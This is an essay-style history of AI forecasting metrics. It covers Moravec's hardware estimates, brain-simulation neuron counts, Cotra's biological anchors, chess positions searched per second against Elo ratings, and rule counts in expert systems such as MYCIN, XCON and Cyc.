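When Moravec began, the prevailing view was that computers were already fast enough. His adviser, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, wrote that human-level intelligence needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec blamed the slow progress on hardware instead. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, the computers available to a typical AI researcher stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and more of them as prices fell.

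He supported this with the record of computer vision. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow patches of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab did. He estimated that Navlab had about the mental power of a housefly. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS to let it pick out objects in clutter.

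The economist Robin Hanson objected that this evidence came from a biased selection of fields. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these seemed to depend on fast computers. Those researchers worked on problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and faster hardware might not help with those at the same rate. Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious and takes enormous computing power to use, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had vastly faster machines.

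He then sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers will be fast enough in year 20. If their funder dismisses all but ten of them and spends the savings on hardware, those ten will have fast enough computers in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. So even in his model, AI needs a certain number of experiments as well as a certain speed, and he had no estimate of that number. Hanson pointed out that without such an estimate, and if adding researchers never made each less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

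Kurzweil also called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He dated the "singularity", a change so rapid that it would rupture human history, to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he shows knowledge of the brain is growing quickly but never estimates when there will be enough of it, so nothing ensures that the software will be ready when the hardware is. The programs that later came closest to passing for people learned mostly from text and weren't designed by copying the brain from scans.

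### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, walking and picking things up, which small children do without thinking, are much harder to program than arithmetic and chess, which people find difficult.

In the 1998 paper he pictured human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. As computers get faster, they flood the landscape from the bottom up. People are best at the skills on the peaks because those mattered for survival during human evolution. They think the foothill skills are harder than they are because few people master them.

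If he is right, a task that is difficult for people can be a poor milestone. A machine that beats a chess champion may look close to human-level intelligence when it is still far from it. The paradox also supports his emphasis on hardware, because the skills that feel effortless would use most of the brain's computing power.

Computers have gained human abilities only partly in the order Moravec predicted. He placed social interaction alongside hand-eye coordination among the hardest abilities for computers to match, but programs could converse fluently about almost any subject before robots could do ordinary housework. One likely reason is that people have written down vast amounts of conversation and explanation for programs to learn from, but no comparable record exists of what it feels like to fold a shirt. Moravec ranked abilities by how much computation they need and did not account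 for how much data there is to learn them from.

### Counting neurons and synapses

Other projects tried to rebuild the brain instead of matching its speed. Their headline figures were the numbers of neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) they simulated.

DARPA started its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to develop brain-like electronics, with IBM, HP and HRL as competing contractors. In November 2009 IBM's team announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. According to the website of the team's leader, Dharmendra Modha (*Archives for 2009*, 2009), the largest model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, about 4.5 per cent of the human cortex. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and was at best about 83 times slower than a real brain.

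The team had published three smaller simulations since 2006, and their sizes closely follow the memory of the computers:

| Simulation | Memory (terabytes) | Synapses | Synapses per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent of a mouse, 2006 | 1 | 52 billion | 52 billion |
| Rat, 2007 | 8 | 461 billion | 58 billion |
| 1 per cent of a human, March 2009 | 32 | 1.97 trillion | 62 billion |
| Cat, November 2009 | 144 | 8.61 trillion | 60 billion |

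From the mouse-scale simulation to the cat-scale one, the number of synapses grew 166-fold and the memory 144-fold, so the synapse count almost entirely reflected how much memory the team could get. Using so many processors efficiently took skill, which is why the project won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

When the researchers stimulated the model, activity spread through it in patterns like those recorded in living brains. The model also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. But it could not see, hunt or find its way around. In a demonstration film, the stimulus was the IBM logo, and the team warned viewers that the model was not learning it. Modha wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat", and explained that neuroscientists could not yet specify how to wire a thinking system.

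### A quarrel over what to count

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who ran the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, called the announcement a hoax. According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he complained that IBM had simulated only "point neurons". A real neuron has thousands of branches, with ion channels along them that affect how signals combine. A point neuron replaces all of this with a simple equation, which Markram thought left out almost everything that mattered.

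Modha had already said that his model did not function like a cat's brain, and he described it to reporters as "cat-scale". Markram's complaint about how the number would sound to the public was fair, but more detail would not necessarily have made the model more capable. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) quotes the neuroscientist Jim Olds, who raised the possibility that the neuron was the wrong unit and that ion channels or parts of the synapse made a brain work. Nobody knew which details produce thought, so nobody could say which count would indicate progress towards it. At the time, no one had simulated even a fruit fly's reaction to sugar water.

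In a 2009 lecture, Markram said that a computer simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In 2013 the European Union made such a simulation the central aim of its Human Brain Project, which had a planned budget of about €1 billion.

| Project | Target | Size reached | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
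| IBM's cortical simulation, 2009 | Cat scale, then possibly human scale in near real time by 2019 | 1.62 billion simple neurons | Reproduce waves and rhythms of brain activity |
| IBM's TrueNorth chip, 2014 | 1 million neurons | 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses | Run trained networks, such as ones that find objects in video, on very little power |
| Blue Brain, 2005–2024 | A human brain | About 31,000 detailed rat neurons in 2015, and later about 4 million | Reproduce activity that experimenters had recorded in rat tissue |
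| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | A simulated human brain | No working simulation of a whole human brain | Provide brain atlases, data and computing for other researchers |

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and it turned to building shared tools for neuroscience, which are useful but do not meet the target.

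DARPA's programme did better against its own metric. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), Modha announced that TrueNorth had delivered the million-neuron processor that DARPA had specified, though he also stated that the team had not built "the brain, or any brain". In 2009 his team had described chips with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses each, or 10,000 per neuron, but TrueNorth had only 256 per neuron. HRL had expected later phases of the programme to reach about 100 million neurons and one trillion synapses, according to Nanowerk (2008). A hundred TrueNorth chips would have that many neurons but only about one-fortieth of the synapses.

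IBM's forecast for 2019 assumed a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second with 4,000 terabytes of memory. The American machine Frontier was the first to reach that speed officially, in 2022, three years later than forecast. In 2012, IBM had already run a model of 530 billion very simple neurons, about six times as many as in a human brain, although it ran some 1,500 times slower than real time. The model did not think, and exceeding the human neuron count did not show how close anyone was to building a working mind.

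### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer must be to run a program as capable as a brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to create such a program. Most modern AI programs are neural networks, which engineers train by running them on examples and adjusting their internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Moravec had mentioned the distinction between training and running a program in 1998, when he suggested that large computers at a factory, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of the ones inside robots, would do the learning.

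Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took several quantities from biology as possible guides to the training compute it would need:

- **Lifetime.** If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (some 30 years) to grow up and learn a profession, the total is 10^24 operations.
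- **Evolution.** If all the nervous systems on Earth performed about 10^25 operations a second between them, for the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons first evolved, the total is 10^41.
- **Neural networks.** Three anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate from existing networks how much training it would need. They differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Guessing the next word takes about a second to check, whereas managing a project might take months. If each example lasts a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more computation.
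- **Genome.** The last anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

To turn these totals into dates, Cotra projected how much companies would spend on training, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that the amount needed would halve every two to three years. At these rates, a requirement ten times larger takes about four more years to become affordable if spending stays flat. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, or about 70 years, so Cotra had to use judgement to weight them. She gave most weight to the neural-network anchors and only 5 per cent to the lifetime anchor, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

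Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 35 per cent chance by 2036. Her two reasons, neither of them based on biology, were that an AI able to speed up AI research might be enough to transform the world and that such a system might need training only on short tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that machines may use computation so differently from brains or evolution that the biological totals are almost no help in estimating how much an AI will need. He said forecasters had used the same trick since Moravec, and that better algorithms could change the requirement by an unknown amount at any time. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he found the report useful for setting rough bounds, because it would be surprising if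 AI needed more computation than evolution had used. He did not read it as picking out a year.

Karnofsky's defence is reasonable, but it leaves the forecast much less useful, because a bound at 10^41 operations rules out very little that mattered to people making plans in 2020. Yudkowsky's criticism applies more to the anchors than to the trends in price and spending, which do limit what anyone can build in a given year.

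By 2026 the lower part of Cotra's range looks more relevant than the upper part. By 2022 companies had used more than 10^24 operations in a single training run, and the resulting programs could write software and answer questions in most academic subjects, though they had not transformed the world by Cotra's definition. Much of their ability came from training to predict the next word, which favours the anchor based on short tasks. Her assumption about algorithms now looks too cautious. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace holds, a tenfold larger requirement becomes affordable in under two years instead of four. It is too early to judge her 2040 median.

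### How useful was the hardware trend?

People who ignored hardware often made worse predictions than Moravec. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were sufficient, and DARPA's planners expected a scout vehicle by 1992. Moravec recalled that in 1998 many experienced researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used estimates of brain speed to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. That forecast may still prove too early, but it looks far less strange than it did. Hardware was also the only relevant quantity with a steady trend going back decades.

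The disappointing years after 2005 may even support the case for hardware. A machine performing 10^14 operations a second would take about 300 years to complete the 10^24 needed to train a modern language model, so nobody could have trained one on such a machine, whatever algorithm they had. Moravec's factory computer, a thousand times faster, would take about four months. Supercomputers reached that speed around 2018, shortly before large language models became impressive, so his passing remark would have been close if taken as the forecast.

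That argument relies heavily on hindsight, however. Moravec offered the factor of 1,000 as a guess, and he based his date for intelligent machines on the price of the computer that would run them. In the 1990s a forecaster could choose an estimate of brain speed anywhere from 10^12 to 10^19 and a budget from $1,000 to several billion. If a given amount of computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, the resulting dates span about half a century. The hardware trend predicted well when each combination of speed and price would be reached, but it gave no reason to prefer one to another.

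People could make that choice with more confidence only after they had an algorithm that kept improving with more computation and data. Before then, the hardware trend was most useful for ruling out early dates for human-level AI, such as 1970, when computers ran at 1 MIPS. A funder in 1998 could not have used it to tell whether to expect human-level AI in 2005 or 2045.

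## Positions searched per second and chess ratings

In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They cited recent developments and the speed of research in the field, in a passage quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, but had no measured trend to extrapolate. Nobody had yet programmed a machine to follow all the rules of chess.

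Three forecasts about computer chess, one optimistic and two pessimistic, were each wrong by more than a decade. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a game at a party. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it would not. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat the strongest program, Chess 4.7, by 3.5 to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. Levy had written in 1973 that he doubted a program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. In January 1988 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later a machine called Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

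By then chess programmers had a better basis for forecasting, because they had measured how much stronger a program became when it searched more positions per second. They used this to estimate the speed needed to beat the world champion, and their estimate was close. Few input metrics in AI's history have predicted performance on a task as well, which makes chess a good case for asking whether such a metric also predicted anything broader.

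### How a program looks ahead

To choose a move, a chess program works out every move it could make, every reply to each, and so on for a fixed number of plies, where a ply is one move by one player. It then scores each final position with a formula, called an evaluation function, that counts the pieces and measures features such as the safety of the king.

Suppose a chess program playing White can either capture a pawn or move a knight. If White captures the pawn, one reply leaves White a pawn ahead (+1) and another wins White's queen (−8). If White moves the knight, the possible scores are 0 and +1. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the capture is worth −8 and the knight move 0, and the program moves the knight. Programmers call this method minimax.

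Searching many moves ahead is difficult because there are so many positions to score. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) puts the number of moves in a typical position at 38, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by 38. Looking eight plies ahead would mean scoring 38^8 positions, or about 4.3 trillion.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning removes most of them without changing the answer. If the program in the example examines the knight move first, it knows that it can get at least 0. As soon as it finds that the capture loses the queen, it can reject the capture and skip Black's other replies. With this shortcut each ply multiplies the work by only about six, and eight plies take 6^8, or about 1.7 million positions. A program that searches S positions a second for t seconds therefore reaches a depth of roughly

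d = log(S × t) / log 6.

To see one ply further in the same time, it has to run six times as fast.

Searching every line to the same depth also causes mistakes. A program that stops halfway through an exchange may count a knight as won when the opponent can recapture on the next move. Most programs therefore follow captures beyond the fixed depth until the position is quiet.

### What another ply was worth

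Chess players already had a good measure of strength in the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_a and player B has R_b, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. If A's rating is 200 points higher, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A can expect 76 points from 100 games, perhaps from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Only the difference between the ratings matters. In 1990 an average tournament player had a rating of about 1500, a master at least 2200 and Kasparov about 2800. Like the Go grades in ICOT's plan, a rating is hard to fake.

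Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and in 1983 it became the first machine to earn a master's rating. Thompson measured the value of search depth by having Belle play against a copy that was identical except that it searched one ply deeper.

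In Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, copies of a chess program searching three to eight plies deep played 20-game matches against copies searching one ply deeper or shallower, for 100 games in all. In the second, a year later, Condon and Thompson had every version from four to nine plies play every other, in 300 games. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 rating points per ply in the first experiment and 217 in the second.

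These averages rest on very few games. In one match the five-ply version beat the four-ply version by 14.5 to 5.5, a score of 0.725, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 170 points. The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n), which here is 0.10, so the true gap could plausibly have been from about 20 to about 430 points. Heinz found that no earlier self-play experiment, on Belle or any other program, had enough games to give a reliable figure. He thought measuring a decline in the gains would take at least 1,000 games per match.

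Most people expected the gains from deeper search to shrink, since no program can do better than perfect play. Thompson's first experiment showed no such decline, but his second hinted at one from about six plies. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) took his results to show a serious tapering beyond eight plies, but reported that it had not happened when faster machines arrived. Two of these machines, Deep Thought and its Carnegie Mellon rival Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and his colleagues guessed that Belle's design might not have suited deep search, or that the newer machines might have gained from looking further along the most forcing lines.

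Heinz showed that deeper search brought diminishing gains for one commercial program, Fritz 6, using 14,650 games between versions that differed by one ply. The gain from an extra ply fell from 169 rating points between six and seven plies to 84 between eleven and twelve. As depth increased, the deeper version still lost about 11 per cent of its games, but it won fewer and drew more. The gains from five plies to twelve add up to 880 points, whereas a steady 200 per ply would give 1,400. Games between copies of one program may be a poor guide to games against people, but the forecasters of the 1990s were probably assuming a steady gain per ply when the gain had begun to shrink.

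### From speed to a date

Ken Thompson made one of the earliest forecasts. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he recalled calculating in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies ahead would be world class. He called the calculation "fake-y", and he was describing it in hindsight.

In 1990, Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of 2552. Its builders published a forecast that year that its successor would play in 1992 at about a billion positions a second, and that this increase alone might well make it stronger than Kasparov. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about six, a machine a thousand times faster can search nearly four plies deeper, since 6^4 is 1,296. At 200 rating points per ply, that adds close to 800 points, which puts the new machine at about 3400.

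The French commentator Pierre Nolot questioned this projection, and Alliot (1990) translated his objection in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. A player rated 3400 would score about 24 points in 25 games against Kasparov, so Nolot asked why the team claimed only that its machine would threaten Kasparov. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the machine's chip, replied that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

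By 1995 the team, now at IBM, had a more careful estimate. When Kasparov beat Deep Thought in 1989, their ratings were about 350 points apart. He had studied the machine's games, so the team added another 200 points to the gap. At 200 points per ply, making up 550 points takes three more plies, which requires 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed. Multiplying Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second by 216 gives about 150 million.

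IBM's new machine, Deep Blue, searched 50 to 100 million positions a second when it lost 4–2 to Kasparov in February 1996. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3.5–2.5, averaging 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) explains that the commonly quoted speed of 200 million was typical only of quieter positions. In three minutes the machine looked 12.2 plies ahead on average, within the range Thompson remembered.

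The estimates of the necessary speed and depth were therefore very good, but a rating curve cannot be used to predict how long a machine will take to build. The predicted date of 1992 was about five years too early, partly because the new chip took more than three years to design.

Speed was only part of the reason Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch. After the 1996 match, Campbell and colleagues decided that it searched well enough, and they spent most of the next year on its evaluation function. They raised the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000, often in response to mistakes it had made against Kasparov or the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. At 200 rating points per ply, going from about 75 million positions a second to 126 million would add only about 60 rating points. The improvement in the match score, from 2 out of 6 to 3.5 out of 6, corresponds to about 180. Six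 games are far too few to measure such a difference, but a gain larger than speed would explain fits the team's account of working mostly on evaluation. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, described speed as secondary in the design of the final chip.

### Stronger play from fewer positions

A person examines about two positions a second, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001). Kasparov had therefore nearly matched a machine that searched tens of millions of times faster than he did. His play showed that excellent chess did not require such fast search, but nobody knew how to program what he did instead.

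Programmers gradually found ways to improve chess programs besides searching faster. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a successor to the program Heinz had tested, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. It ran on an ordinary two-processor computer and searched about 8 million positions a second, about one-sixteenth of Deep Blue's speed.

With AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, playing strength no longer depended on search speed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no evaluation function. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search concentrates on the moves with high probabilities. After each game the program plays against itself, the training procedure raises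 the probabilities of the moves that the search preferred and brings the network's estimates closer to the actual result. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn produces better examples for training the network.

In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, scoring 64 points. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, half as many as Belle in 1980, while Stockfish searched about 70 million. By the old rule, a machine 875 times slower searches 3.8 plies less deeply and is about 750 rating points weaker, so AlphaZero should have scored about one point.

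*truth from zero* (2017) lists the conditions that handicapped Stockfish: exactly one minute per move regardless of difficulty, no library of openings, and only a gigabyte of memory in which its 64 processor threads could share results. Stockfish still drew half its games with Black. In 2018, DeepMind addressed most of these complaints with a 1,000-game match under normal tournament timing, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

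| Machine | Positions per second | Rating or result |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1983 | 160,000 | Master (2200) |
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 750,000 | 2552 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | About 8 million | Beat Kramnik, 4–2 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 | Beat Stockfish, 64–36 |

AlphaZero did vastly more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish did, so its lower search rate does not mean that it needed less computing. It played on four chips that Google had designed for neural networks, but most of its computing took place before the match, when DeepMind used 5,000 such chips to generate its practice games. Positions per second was an informative measure from Belle to Deep Blue because those machines did similar work on each position. It is less informative when the work per position differs,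 and ICOT's inference rate had the same weakness once the project changed languages.

### Chess as a test of intelligence

Besides a chess champion, Simon and Newell predicted that within "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. Chess seemed a natural route to this goal because people had long treated it as the highest test of intellect. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave more practical reasons for studying chess in 1950. The moves and the goal are exactly defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and playing against a human gives a clear measure of success. He hoped the techniques would carry over to more useful problems. *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (2022) discusses Luke Muehlhauser's survey of old forecasts.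 Muehlhauser suggests that some early optimism came from treating chess as roughly equivalent to AI as a whole.

That view was reasonable as long as a program had to play as people do to be strong, by recognising patterns, making plans and ignoring most of the legal moves. A program with those abilities might well be able to use them on other problems. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues recall an "emulation camp" that wanted programs to play like people and an "engineering camp" that would use whatever worked. In the 1970s programmers discovered that ratings rose almost linearly with search depth, and the engineering camp took over. Its machines became champions without the abilities that had made chess seem important. Deep Blue could not have played draughts, because its designers had wired the moves of the chess pieces into its chips.

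McCarthy, who had lost the bet with Levy, was unhappy with how this had happened. He often repeated a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. In 1997 he complained in the journal *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He objected to the field rewarding tournament wins over finding out how people play well while considering so few positions, not to the study of chess itself.

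The historian Nathan Ensmenger took the comparison further in "Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?" (2012). Historians of biology had shown that the choice of the fruit fly influenced which questions geneticists asked, and Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess did the same to AI research in the 1970s. Ratings help to explain this influence, because a programmer who moved to a faster computer could expect a higher rating within months, while one who tried to make a program plan like a person might have nothing to show for years. Ratings made chess easy to study, but they also drew people towards the methods that raised them fastest. If Moravec's paradox is right, studying chess was also unlikely to reveal much about the hardest parts of intelligence.

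The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more general objection, using the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy". The fallacy is to treat an early success as a step towards the final goal without knowing whether the same path leads there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

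This was not true of chess, where programmers kept taking similar steps and reached the top level of play. Dreyfus, who had ridiculed chess programs, lost to one in 1967. The fallacy does, however, describe the larger inference from chess to intelligence. Thompson and his successors had measured how speed related to ratings and could check those measurements as machines improved, but nobody had measured how a chess rating related to competence at anything else.

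The best reply is that games research produced methods that outlasted the chess machines. Schaeffer counted games research among the most successful work in AI. Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM learned by playing against itself in the 1950s, and Deep Thought's builders tuned the weights in its evaluation function to match the moves in 900 master games. AlphaZero took learning from games much further, using the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), though each game needed its own network and training. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero to find quicker ways of multiplying matrices and, in a system named AlphaProof, to prove theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

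This is good evidence that Shannon was right about games as a place to develop techniques, but much weaker evidence that positions per second was a useful metric. AlphaZero's search method came largely from computer Go, where alpha-beta search worked badly and programmers had to find alternatives. Someone choosing what to fund in 1997 based on search speed would have paid for faster chess chips.

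### General-purpose programs at the chessboard

Language models, which learn mainly from text, have broad abilities but play modest chess, the opposite of Deep Blue. An informal test, *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, compared four OpenAI models, human opposition and a player that moved at random in six different games, including chess. The scores fit a tournament in which each side met every other once. The human side won all five of its chess games. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, lost to the human side and won its other four. GPT-4o scored two points, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo one and a half each, and the random player one.

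Five games are even weaker evidence than Thompson's twenty, and newer models may play better. But the test does show that ranking systems by chess rating can put a less general system first. GPT-5 can do far more kinds of task than Deep Blue could, but it lost to a human whom Deep Blue would almost certainly have beaten.

The ranking makes more sense when it compares only the language models. GPT-5 was the best of the four at chess and over all six games, and it again scored four points at a chess variant invented for the test. OpenAI had not built any of these models to play chess, so they had to rely on abilities they also use for other tasks. In that situation, a chess score may be some evidence of general ability. This stopped being the case for the dedicated machines once their designers began building hardware to raise the score.

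## Counts of rules and facts in knowledge-based systems

Chess programmers made their machines stronger by searching more positions. Other researchers tried to avoid most of that search by giving programs more knowledge, which they measured by counting rules or facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, explained why such a count might matter. Their Knowledge Principle states that a program does a difficult task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. They accepted that speed alone might be enough for a few tasks with a fixed goal, such as beating every human at chess, but expected it to be a poor substitute for knowledge in most others.

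### Knowledge in place of search

Their best evidence came from Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others built at Stanford to work out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. In one problem, Dendral had to find how the atoms in C₂₀H₄₃N were joined. Each added source of knowledge left fewer structures to consider:

| Knowledge added | Structures remaining |
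|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives clues to how atoms are connected | 1 |

A program without this knowledge would have to search about 43 million times faster to finish in the same time. But the table gives little support for counting rules or facts, because the kinds of knowledge it lists differed greatly in how much they narrowed the search. The first principles of chemistry removed only about a sixth of the remaining structures, and the resonance rules then removed more than a million and left one.

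Lenat and Feigenbaum expected ability to rise unevenly with knowledge. Below a first threshold, a program lacks the knowledge to formulate its problem properly. Above it, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the program is as good as a typical practitioner. After that, new knowledge mostly covers rare cases. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would be enough to reach the practitioner's level in many useful tasks, and that doubling that number would go much of the way to covering everything the experts knew. On this account, a rule count indicates ability only within one task, and is a weaker guide to it once the program is competent.

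### How a rule fires

MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. One of its rules, slightly simplified, was that if bacteria are rod-shaped, Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and able to grow without oxygen, they are probably *Bacteroides*.

Like Prolog, MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. If a rule depended on the shape of the bacteria, for instance, and the shape wasn't yet recorded, MYCIN looked for another rule that could determine it, or asked the doctor. Once all of a rule's conditions held, the rule "fired", and MYCIN added the conclusion to its data on the patient.

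R1, which John McDermott wrote for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), worked forwards. It started with a customer's order and applied any rule whose conditions the order met. For example, a rule might add a cable if the order included a disk drive but no cable to connect it. Adding the cable might then trigger a rule about where to put it in the cabinet.

Both programs used simple, exhaustive procedures to choose rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum took this as evidence that the programs' power came from their knowledge rather than their reasoning methods.

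### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN's developers tested its advice by giving cases of meningitis to the program and to doctors, including specialists at Stanford. Outside experts then judged the proposed treatments without knowing who or what had proposed them, and found MYCIN's at least as acceptable as the specialists'. The program had only a few hundred rules, well within the range that Lenat and Feigenbaum later gave for competence, but the test would have been just as convincing with 50 or 5,000. The test covered only the choice of treatment for meningitis.

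DEC could judge R1, which it renamed XCON, by whether customers' orders had all the necessary parts and the parts fitted together. The number of rules grew from hundreds to thousands, largely because DEC kept bringing out new computers and components. Engineers had to add rules for these and revise old ones that no longer applied. XCON needed the extra rules to keep doing its job, so the rising count measured the growth of DEC's catalogue and how much the engineers had to maintain, as well as the program's ability.

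### From one task to common sense

Expert systems failed abruptly outside their subjects, a weakness that researchers called brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. In another of their examples, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still make large parts, but that small ones might fall through the hole. A factory scheduling program would probably have no way to represent the hole.

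Connecting many expert systems would not solve this, because each simplifies the world in its own way. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that people cope with surprises by falling back on general knowledge and by drawing analogies with distant subjects. They called this the Breadth Hypothesis, and admitted that they had less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle. If it was right, the important count was how much common knowledge a program held. They estimated that a program would need around 20 to 50 per cent of what ordinary people know.

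Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, the American industry consortium. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described a plan to encode about 400 articles of different types from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything their writers had assumed that readers already knew. For instance, an article on coke says that people use it to extract metal from ore, but not that they do this only because the metal is worth more than the coke and the ore. Similarly, someone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news.

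The team stored this knowledge in frames. A frame describes one concept in labelled slots. For example, the frame for coke had a colour slot filled with "grey". The team expected to have about 10,000 frames after 400 articles. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would then enter the rest of the encyclopedia's 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying a similar entry and editing it. The team estimated that this would take 150 person-years at one paragraph a day.

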